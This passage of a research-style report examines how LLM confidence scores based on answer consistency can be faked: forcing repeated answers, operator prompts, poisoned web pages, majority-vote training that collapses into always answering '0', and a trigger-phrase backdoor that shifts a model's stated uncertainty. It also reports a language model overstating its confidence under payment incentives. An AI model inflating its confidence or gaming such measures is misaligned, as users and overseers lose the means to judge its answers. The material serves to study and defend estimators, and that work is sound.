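Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. In its simplest form it needs only text. The estimator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

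$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where *p*ₐ for a group *a* is the share of answers in that group, and the sum runs over all groups *c*. The five bridge dates fall into groups of two, two and one, so their entropy is about 1.05 with natural logarithms. Five identical answers would give 0. Semantic entropy uses more information than a count of meanings, because nine answers against one produce a lower value than five against five. Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 for it on TriviaQA, a little above P(True).

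Verbal confidence needs the least access because it is written in the model's answer. It can work very well on current models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 and 0.937 respectively. The researchers also asked each question three more times and measured how often the new answers matched the original. This consistency feature had a lower AUROC, at 0.765 and 0.790.

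This does not show that the estimator of Pedapati and colleagues is obsolete. Agreement among three extra answers can take only four values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score, whereas the full estimator uses more answers and more kinds of variation. The figures are also imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. Verbal confidence, meanwhile, is sensitive to how it is requested. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in different but equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed an 80% cut-off for 4% to 9% of the answers.

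On harder tasks, verbal confidence can be close to useless. *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.56 to 0.69 on mathematics.

Some of the gap between the two papers may come from how answers were marked. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic matching had marked seven correct answers wrong, for example because a full name replaced a surname. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Xu and colleagues marked HotpotQA by exact match with no human check, so their figures for it may be too low. But marking cannot easily explain the poor results in mathematics, where Xu and colleagues used software designed to recognise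 equivalent answers. Question difficulty and the choice of smaller models probably matter too.

Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations require the most access. Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and a classifier can learn which patterns in them accompany correct answers. Reading activations usually requires the model's weights, so outsiders can build these classifiers for open models but not for closed commercial ones.

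Xu and colleagues trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a question and an answer and predict from its own hidden states whether the answer was right. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.757 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.596 for a Qwen model trained to state its confidence accurately. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier scored 0.724 and the other model 0.646. Training the classifier for too long made it worse on new data, which the researchers think is why verbal confidence did better in some earlier comparisons.

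In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) measure consistency inside the model. They push the hidden states behind each token in the direction that makes that token less likely, and measure how quickly the model's output changes. An answer that stays the same under a strong push gets a higher score. In tests on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, this method cut ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points on average, compared with the best earlier method.

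Activation classifiers can perform poorly on unfamiliar questions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained simple ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Across 11 open models, the classifiers reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on that dataset, but classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets together largely fixed this for the newer models. The classifiers also failed to transfer from one model to another, because activations are specific to each model. The consistency features of Pedapati and colleagues did transfer, since repeated or conflicting answers are not model-specific in the same way.

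### When a model repeats its mistakes

Even without manipulation, consistency features fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If the chatbot had replied "May 1921" to all five questions about the bridge, similarity would be 1, there would be one meaning, and the invented formula would give σ(4 − 1) ≈ 0.95. The score would be the same whether or not the bridge opened in May 1921.

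Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be the kind that resampling cannot expose.

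They then tested how well four kinds of estimator separated each type of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Estimator | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied, but it did worse than chance on self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers come from models that also produced a few alternatives, so the errors look slightly more reliable than the correct answers. Even the activation classifier lost much of its accuracy on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87 by adding a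 classifier that used another model's activations, which helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes.

Karimi and colleagues try to correct for this problem, which they call the wrong-consensus trap. In their invented example, a model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Their method raises the uncertainty score when a group of similar answers looks fragile, for instance because its members are loosely related. In the example, the increase is enough to make the model withhold the answer. But the method multiplies the odds of uncertainty, so it would have done nothing if all ten answers had been "Sydney", because those odds would have been zero.

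The output-based methods fail mainly on misconceptions. TruthfulQA's questions target false beliefs that are common among people, and therefore common in the text models learn from. On this dataset, Cho and colleagues found that semantic entropy reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of only 0.58 for Qwen2 7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. Average entropy was higher for wrong answers than for right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be of much use. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) reached an AUC between 0.93 and 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, about as good as a classifier on the model's activations.

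The 0.58 figure may be unusually low. Karimi and colleagues report 0.71 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with Mistral 7B, while Cho and colleagues report 0.55. Karimi's team sampled ten answers per question, and Cho's sampled five. Cho's team also used right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark, which may put semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it measures a model's uncertainty about a question, not whether a particular answer is right. In both studies, semantic entropy missed many of the errors.

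The problem also occurs in newer models. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, all three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight. Reasoning may even make agreement less informative. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which left the weights unchanged. He asked each question eight times and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. On a set of mathematics problems, the rate for the smaller model rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across both models and five datasets.

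Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user is therefore better off with the reasoning model overall, but agreement among its answers is less useful for spotting the questions it still gets wrong. An estimator trained on models without reasoning might give agreement too much weight when scoring a reasoning model, though nobody in these studies tested that directly.

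Althoubi found a more drastic change in another feature, the probability of the answer's tokens. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability was a sign of correctness when reasoning was off and a sign of error when it was on. A logistic regression with a fixed positive weight on that feature would therefore rank answers in the wrong order when reasoning was on. In the same experiments, output length alone predicted correctness on one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.965, so it would have made an excellent confidence score there, even though length doesn't make an answer true.

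The features that Pedapati and colleagues use have the same limitation. Their procedure uses reference answers only during training, and after that the estimator measures how a model behaves when someone repeats or rewords a question. That behaviour often correlates with correctness, strongly enough for an AUROC of 0.96 in the best case. But the features do not measure correctness directly, so the score is reliable only where the correlation found in training still holds.

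## Why knowing the features could let someone fake reliability

A developer can deliberately exploit the weakness of consistency features. The chatbot in the bridge example scored about 0.20 because it gave three different dates in five answers. If its developer makes it always repeat the first date it gives, the score rises to about 0.95, although the date is no more likely to be right.

The damage is clearer over many questions. Suppose users ask the chatbot 200. On 100 of them, it gives the same answer every time and gets 95 right. On the other 100, its answers vary, as they did about the bridge, and it gets 20 right. The table shows what happens when the developer makes it answer all 200 consistently.

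| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 115 of 200 | 115 of 200 |
| Average score | 0.575 | 0.953 |
| ECE | about 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Before the change, a user could catch 80 of the 85 errors by checking only the answers scored 0.20. Afterwards every answer has the same score, so the user cannot use it to decide which answers to check.

### Inventing, tampering and gaming

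Gaming a confidence estimator means changing the behaviour it measures while leaving the estimator itself alone. A company could also use cruder methods to make bad answers look good. It could print "95%" beside every answer without computing anything, or it could tamper with a real estimator, for instance by raising the constant *b* in the logistic regression so that every score comes out higher.

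Anyone who can run an untampered copy of the estimator will expose an invented number or a doctored formula, because the copy will produce a different score. This check doesn't detect gaming, because the untampered copy also produces 0.95. Only a comparison with known correct answers does.

Gaming is also easier to defend in public than lying to customers by printing an invented number. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage. For example, a company whose chatbot gives steady answers can truthfully say that customers like them.

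### The argument in five premises

Pedapati and colleagues give their warning about adversaries without spelling out the reasoning behind it. For the warning to come true through gaming, five things have to hold:

1. Users rely more on answers with high scores.
2. Someone can move the features without changing correctness.
3. Some party knows the features and influences the outputs.
4. That party gains from trust it has not earned.
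5. The change goes unnoticed long enough to matter.

The experiments on displayed confidence support the first premise. The effects were modest, but even a modest shift in reliance would be worth a lot to a company with millions of users. Software can also rely on displayed confidence, accepting every answer above a cut-off without checking the evidence and sending the rest to a human reviewer. With a cut-off of 0.9, the software would at first accept 100 answers from the chatbot in the table, five of them wrong. After the change, it would accept all 200, including 85 wrong ones.

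The second premise is harder to defend, because consistent answers do tend to be correct more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness. A developer who made a model settle on one answer might therefore also make it more accurate, especially if that answer was the one the model gave most often. In Althoubi's experiments, taking a majority vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on one set of mathematics problems, and 9% to 16% on other benchmarks.

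That is a real improvement, but the score would improve far more. If voting removed a quarter of the 85 errors in the table, about 64 would remain, each now with a score of 0.95.

A model's answers can also agree for reasons other than knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, a model may keep choosing the same answer partly because of its position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also found that a leading model was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where its answers showed at least 80% agreement. Althoubi identifies it as GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and points out that the data came from students' runs with no record of the exact model version, so the 48% is a rough figure.

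A model could even be consistent by replying "it depends" to every question, and it would score 0.95 on the invented formula. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency, but warn that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining such training with rewards for being helpful and specific.

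### Who could do it

Five kinds of party could satisfy the third premise, though they differ a great deal in what they know and control.

| Party | What it is likely to know | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model's creator | The published features, and how its own model scores on them | Training, default settings, and how a hosted service handles repeated questions |
| Someone who fine-tunes the model (trains an existing model further) | The published features | The extra training, but not the original |
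| An operator who builds a product on the model | Which score its customers look at | The standing instructions that the model receives before each question |
| An author of documents that the model retrieves | Perhaps only that chatbots read the page | The text that the model reads |
| A promoter with a favourite model | Scores for many models and questions | Which of them the audience sees |

An adversary could raise a confidence score without knowing which estimator a buyer uses or its exact weights. They would only need to know whether each feature raises or lowers the score. Repeating one answer moves all ten of the consistency features that Pedapati and colleagues use toward higher confidence, and it also lowers semantic entropy. An adversary who has read one paper on consistency could therefore raise scores from several estimators. Designers could try to keep the features secret, but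 secrecy raises separate problems.

The creator has the most power to fake reliability, because outsiders who test a hosted model depend on the creator's servers to carry out their requests. Althoubi describes another researcher who tried to switch a hosted model's reasoning mode on and off and found that the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. Nothing suggests bad faith in that case, but an estimator that uses five random draws also depends on the provider to generate them, and a provider could return one stored answer five times. Altered prompts would offer limited protection, because a passage with one sentence tripled or all its common words removed looks unlike anything a customer would write, and a provider could learn to recognise it.

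Anyone with a copy of an open model can change the same behaviour by fine-tuning it, and researchers have tested how far such training raises measured confidence. Operators have less control but need less skill; one could instruct a chatbot to give a single definite date and never mention alternatives. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) includes a search for prompts that would make a model confident when wrong and unconfident when right, while leaving its accuracy unchanged.

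Someone who writes a document that a chatbot reads could also make a wrong answer look reliable. Suppose every sentence on a web page gives May 1921 as the date the bridge opened, and that date is false. None of the alterations that Pedapati and colleagues make to a passage would remove the date, so a chatbot that answered from the page would give the same wrong date each time. The writer could do this without knowing about confidence estimators, but only for questions that lead the chatbot to that page.

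A promoter can mislead an audience through selection alone, without changing any model. If a promoter shows a chatbot only on questions it answers consistently, the audience sees high scores that are weak evidence about its other answers. A promoter can also choose among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, where a handful of providers privately tested several variants before release and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Even if ten variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 4.6 points above the true level.

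Choosing what to show does not change any feature, so it falls outside the definition of gaming. It belongs on the list because it leads the audience to the same misplaced trust, and because the scores shown are all genuine.

### When gaming pays

The standard model of this situation comes from Hardt and colleagues, who describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each Contestant on the basis of some features. Contestant starts with features *x* and may change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). A rational Contestant chooses the *y* that maximises

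$$f(y) - c(x, y)$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2, so a rejected Contestant will change its features whenever it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. An already accepted Contestant will not change its features. Jury wants to classify each Contestant by its original features.

"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number correlates with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books, which cost less than a school place is worth. The children learn nothing from them.

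To apply this to confidence scores, let Jury be a purchasing platform that labels a chatbot "reliable" if its average score exceeds 0.90, and let Contestant be the developer. If the label would bring in $2 million of sales and making the chatbot repeat itself costs $50,000, the developer has a reason to do it. Developers whose chatbots have nearly qualified should be the most tempted. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), parties close to the threshold choose manipulation that takes little effort but might fail over improvement that is certain to work but takes much more effort.

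Jury can plan for this. A school that expects every family to buy 50 extra books could raise its requirement by 50. Hardt and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about how hard features are to change, a designer can find rules that stay close to the best achievable accuracy after everyone has responded. The method works when high values are hard to fake. They tested it on spam reviews, where a spammer could avoid detection by deleting a link to malicious software, but the message would then lose its purpose. Agreement between answers lacks this protection because its maximum is 1, a developer can easily reach that maximum, and the platform cannot demand more.

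This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a list of four mechanisms that can produce the collapse, two of which apply directly here. In the causal kind, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged. For example, a model that knows a fact will answer consistently, but making its answers consistent does not teach it the fact. In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal.

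A similar trade-off applies when a model states its own confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that loses points for inaccurate confidence but gains when a supervisor approves its plan. A common penalty is the squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and its true chance of success. If the supervisor approves plans at 80% and the agent's true chance of success is 60%, the agent loses (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 points by claiming 80%. It does better by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than that. Because the gap is squared, the penalty discourages large exaggerations much more than small ones.

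Reputation is the obvious reason to doubt the fourth premise. A seller whose "95%" answers keep failing should lose customers, and that loss could easily outweigh a few extra sales. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this objection mathematically. A user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent to try it, for a fee that is less of a burden than the effort. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed, reports high or low confidence, and collects the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how honest or capable the agent is, and she updates her opinion after each result.

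In the two-round version of this game, honest reporting cannot last. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation, and it would. When a single failure would lose the agent its next job, and it cares enough about that job, it exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. When its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates on all of them. Reputation therefore does little to restrain the agents that users trust most.

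Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. They also gave the model real mathematics questions, on which it had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 under the game's incentives. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, accuracy fell from 86.8% outside the game to 74.0% in it.

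These results concern verbal confidence from a single model talking to a simulated customer, so they do not show that any company has gamed an estimator. But they weaken the claim that reputation alone would prevent gaming. In one respect, gaming is safer for the seller than bluffing, because the inflated number comes from someone else's estimator, which the seller can blame when answers are wrong.

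### How long it could go unnoticed

The chatbot in the table has an average score 38 points above its accuracy, so a tester with 20 marked questions would probably notice that far too many of its answers were wrong. If buyers routinely ran such tests, the fifth premise would fail for gaming on that scale.

Smaller exaggerations are much harder to detect. Lovén and colleagues prove that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, so halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number needed. If a score is 80% but the true figure is 70%, about 100 checked answers are usually enough to make a tester suspicious. If the true figure is 75%, it takes about 400. A patient adversary would exaggerate by only a few points, which could be enough to overtake a rival in a ranking.

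Each of those observations also requires someone to find out whether an answer was right. Ordinary users often never do, unlike the user in the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, who sees the result of every task she hands over. Even a user who discovers a mistake learns little about whether the score is accurate, since a score of 95% allows for one error in 20. The fifth premise is therefore strong for modest gaming aimed at individuals but weak for blatant gaming aimed at buyers with a test set.

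### Gaming and improvement

Plenty of honest work also raises scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, compare a student who studies for a test with one who cheats. Both get a better mark, but only one has learned the material. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this intuition into a definition. If *Y* is the quality that a rule should predict, the improvement that the rule brings about is

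$$I = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to the rule}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ before}]$$

The rule encourages improvement if *I* is above zero, and gaming otherwise. For a confidence score, *Y* is whether the answer is correct.

An estimator might use a single published feature, the model's share of correct answers on a new exam that independent experts write every month and keep secret until the test. A developer that cares only about sales could set out to raise this feature and succeed after a year of work. Like an adversary, the developer would know the feature, control the outputs and profit from the extra trust. But it could raise the feature only by making the model right more often, so the second premise fails and users' extra trust is deserved.

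Pres and colleagues want models to be consistent partly to stop sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to match the user's stated opinion. A developer who trained a model for that reason might make all its answers steadier, including the wrong ones. If the score rose and accuracy did not, that would meet the definition of gaming even though no adversary was involved.

If a real exam's questions leak, a developer can train the model to memorise them, which raises its score without making it more accurate on other questions. The exam must also resemble what users ask. And because the score measures the model as a whole, it cannot help users decide which particular answers to check, which is the main reason to want features like agreement.

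Many changes are part improvement and part gaming. Early work on strategic classification assumed that changing one's features never changes the underlying quality. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption, so one model can include both improvement and gaming. For example, if the majority vote discussed earlier removed a quarter of the chatbot's errors, accuracy would rise from 57.5% to about 68%, while the average score would rise to 95%. This counts as improvement under the definition from Miller and colleagues, because *I* is positive. But only about 11 points of users' extra trust would be justified, and the remaining 27 would be misplaced.

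Developers take whichever route requires less effort. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule that looks only at a symptom of quality still leads people to improve, because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone. Scoring agreement could in principle work the same way, if teaching a model more facts were the easiest way to make its answers agree. But returning a stored answer takes almost no effort, so an estimator based on agreement mostly rewards repetition.

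Combining several features can help if cheating on one does not raise the others. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the example of a restaurant on a review site that counts both ratings and visits. The owner could pay for fake reviews and pay people to visit, but better food would raise both numbers, so a well-chosen balance of the two can make improving the food the better investment. A single trick raises all ten consistency features, so they offer no such balance.

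Agreement with another company's model would be a more useful addition, since a developer cannot make a rival's model repeat its mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when a Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. This feature still falls short of the hard case, because a model could increase its agreement by copying the rival's errors. Some errors are also common to many models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that confident mistakes often recurred across prompts and, in a small exploratory check, across models from different providers.

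## Raising measured confidence by training the model

A developer can train a model to give more consistent answers. The closest evidence on the effects of such training comes from researchers who rewarded a model when its answers agreed with each other. They wanted to improve its reasoning without paying anyone to supply correct answers, and were not trying to fool a confidence estimator.

They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Normally a program awards the score by comparing each answer with a known solution. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known solution with a vote. Their model answers the same problem 32 times, and each answer *y* earns a reward of

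$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the most common final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 20 of the 32 answers are "12", those 20 get one point each and the average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63, whether or not 12 is correct. The average reward is the share of answers that agree with the majority. That share is a consistency feature, so this training directly raises the kind of quantity that Pedapati and colleagues' estimator measures.

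### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems and tested it on separate contest problems. The model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each collection. With two of them, the peak matched that of a model trained on correct answers. With the third, a difficult set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers produced.

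The gains on DAPO did not last. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer is always consistent.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. They give two examples of its answers. The correct answer was 68.4 grams for a question about a sucrose solution, and a formula for one about a moment of inertia. The model answered 0 to both and earned full reward because its other attempts also ended in 0. Its reasoning before each 0 contained the correct answer, so it could still solve the problems, but its final answer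 no longer depended on the solution.

An estimator that compares short final answers would measure complete agreement here. Five answers of 0 would score 0.95 on the invented formula from the bridge example. Comparing whole responses would work better on the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, because the text before its final answer was close to random.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could game a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They propose rewarding consistent reasoning instead. At each step of a solution, their method checks whether the model leans towards that solution's final answer or towards an answer it gave on another attempt. In correct solutions, the model tends to settle on its final answer early. On a mathematics test, a small Llama model trained this way got 51.2% right,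 compared with 51.8% for one trained on correct answers.

However, this measure would not stop a model that has already collapsed. If every attempt ends in 0, no step can favour a different answer, so the formula counts every step as consistent. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on questions that draw several different answers.

### Agreement that rises faster than accuracy

A model that becomes somewhat more accurate and much more consistent is more worrying than one that answers 0 to everything. Any accuracy test would expose the second model, so it is useless to an adversary.

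Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked accuracy and the share of answers in the majority while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest. The majority share rose much faster with a majority-vote reward than with a reward for correct answers. With the majority-vote reward, it soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time. This training raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with correct answers raised it to 62.7%, but that is an upper bound rather than a fair comparison, because the model trained on the test problems and their answers.

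Accuracy almost tripled, but the model still got only about one problem in five right, and an estimator that relied on agreement would have given it scores near the top of the estimator's range. Yang and colleagues gave less weight to problems on which the model produced very few different answers, to discourage premature agreement. Together with a new way of counting votes, this raised average accuracy over three tests only from 51.6% to 53.8%.

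Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the AIME 2024 problems without showing it the answers. For nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt, but its accuracy did not collapse. They suggest that with so few problems, the model settles on the majority answer to each one and then cannot increase its reward further. With a large supply of new problems, training continues to change the model until it gives the same answer to all of them.

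The AIME result resembles the earlier worked example of gaming, in which complete agreement cut the AUROC to 0.50. But the model was trained on those problems, and its answers to new ones might still vary.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) provides the best measurement of a modest effect. It compares two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the same problems in the same order, one with majority-vote rewards and the other with rewards based on correct answers. The gap between average agreement and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the majority-vote copy and stayed at 9 or 10 in the other.

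The two copies were equally accurate on the training problems for the first 15 steps, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy then would have seen no difference. By the end, a user who treated agreement as the probability of being right would have overrated both copies, especially the majority-vote copy. A careful adversary would want this pattern, though here it was a side effect of honest training.

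### Why rewarding agreement often works

A model can learn from its own votes even though the majority is sometimes wrong and the vote brings in no new facts. Wilson and colleagues explain that each training step adds up the adjustments suggested by a batch of many problems and makes one change to the model's shared parameters. With the batch sizes they examined, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore does little damage, though many can do a lot if they push the model the same way.

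They split the majority-vote update into a part that points in the same direction as the update from correct answers and a part that points sideways. The size of the sideways part, relative to the correct update, is *R*:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here *B* is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority. The typical size is *s*ₑ for the sideways errors and *s*ᵍ for the correct adjustments. ρₑ measures how much the errors share a direction with one another, and ρᵍ measures the same for the correct adjustments, where 0 means unrelated.

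Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and correct adjustments are the same size, and ρᵍ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, *R* falls from 0.29 in a batch of 256 problems to 0.03 in a batch of 25,600, because the errors cancel out while the correct adjustments add up. If the errors share a direction as strongly as the correct adjustments do, *R* falls only from 0.54 to 0.50, so adding more problems barely helps.

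To test this, the researchers corrupted correct labels in two ways. They flipped some at random, and flipped a similar share by a rule based on response length. The table gives their estimate of how closely the resulting training update would match the direction of the correct one. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that training would push the model the wrong way. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

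| Share of labels flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes behaved like random errors. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates for majority-vote updates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. Training could also correct some wrong majorities on problems the model hadn't practised. Before training, the majority was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. Training made it right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

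Training on correct answers still worked better. After 20 steps, the two kinds of training had improved the accuracy of single answers on a mathematics test by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with correct answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote training, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have given most often.

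### When agreement stops tracking correctness

The collapse is compatible with the theory, because answering 0 to every question is an extreme case of an error with a shared direction. Wilson and colleagues also followed their model for only 20 steps, whereas the model trained on DAPO took hundreds of steps to fail. Even over those 20 steps, the errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

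The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman and colleagues found lasting gains from majority-vote rewards only in models already specialised in mathematics. A general Llama model with 3 billion parameters began to benefit after they trained it on examples with written-out reasoning, and benefited most when they also trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Rewarding concentrated token probabilities, which are close to what some other estimators measure, led to a collapse in every setting.

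Training on easy problems is safer than training on hard ones. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse during three full passes over the problems. Training was also stable, with similar accuracy, when they took the votes from the original model and never updated them. However, Wilson and colleagues measured far less of the correct update from such fixed votes than from fresh ones.

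Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where many wrong answers have a common cause. Semantic entropy missed many errors on such questions even in models that had not been trained to give consistent answers. Training for consistency could therefore harm a consistency score most on the questions where it was already weakest, although none of these experiments tested that.

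The analogy with gaming has other limits. Nobody in these studies was attacking an estimator or ran the estimator of Pedapati and colleagues before and after training. The models were small, and most tasks had short answers that a program could check. The estimator also rewords questions and rearranges passages, so a model that has learned to give the same answer each time to one wording may still give different answers to another.

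An adversary would also have to stop training before the collapse, which isn't difficult for anyone who has some correct answers to check against. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak with 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, and a dishonest developer could run the same check. Moderate training of this kind would usually make the model more accurate as well, so part of the higher score would be deserved.

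### A hidden switch for uncertainty

A developer can also train a model to change its confidence only when the input contains a particular trigger. Behaviour that depends on a trigger in this way is called a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a model ignores users' mistaken suggestions about the capital of Peru unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The model answers ordinary questions as accurately as before, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the problem.

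Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built an early backdoor that targeted uncertainty. They trained four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. The training aimed to make each model spread its probability almost evenly over the six options when the trigger was present, while keeping its original answer on all questions. A model that had put 95% on option B might, with the trigger, put only slightly more on B than on each of the others, so it would still choose B but appear very uncertain.

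With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. The researchers counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, however small, so a high rate does not mean a large effect. Mistral's rate fell to 76.8% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 57.2% on medical exam questions, while the other three models remained highly vulnerable in both tests.

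The backdoor was hard to remove. When Zeng and colleagues trained the altered Mistral model on another 2,000 clean questions, the attack still worked every time. Deleting the 20% of parameters closest to zero reduced its success rate only to 76.8%. The experiment shows that training can separate a model's confidence from its choice of answer. It doesn't show how easily someone could do the same to a current chatbot that writes free text, because it covered only multiple-choice questions and all four models are now more than two years old.

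### Changing confidence in one region

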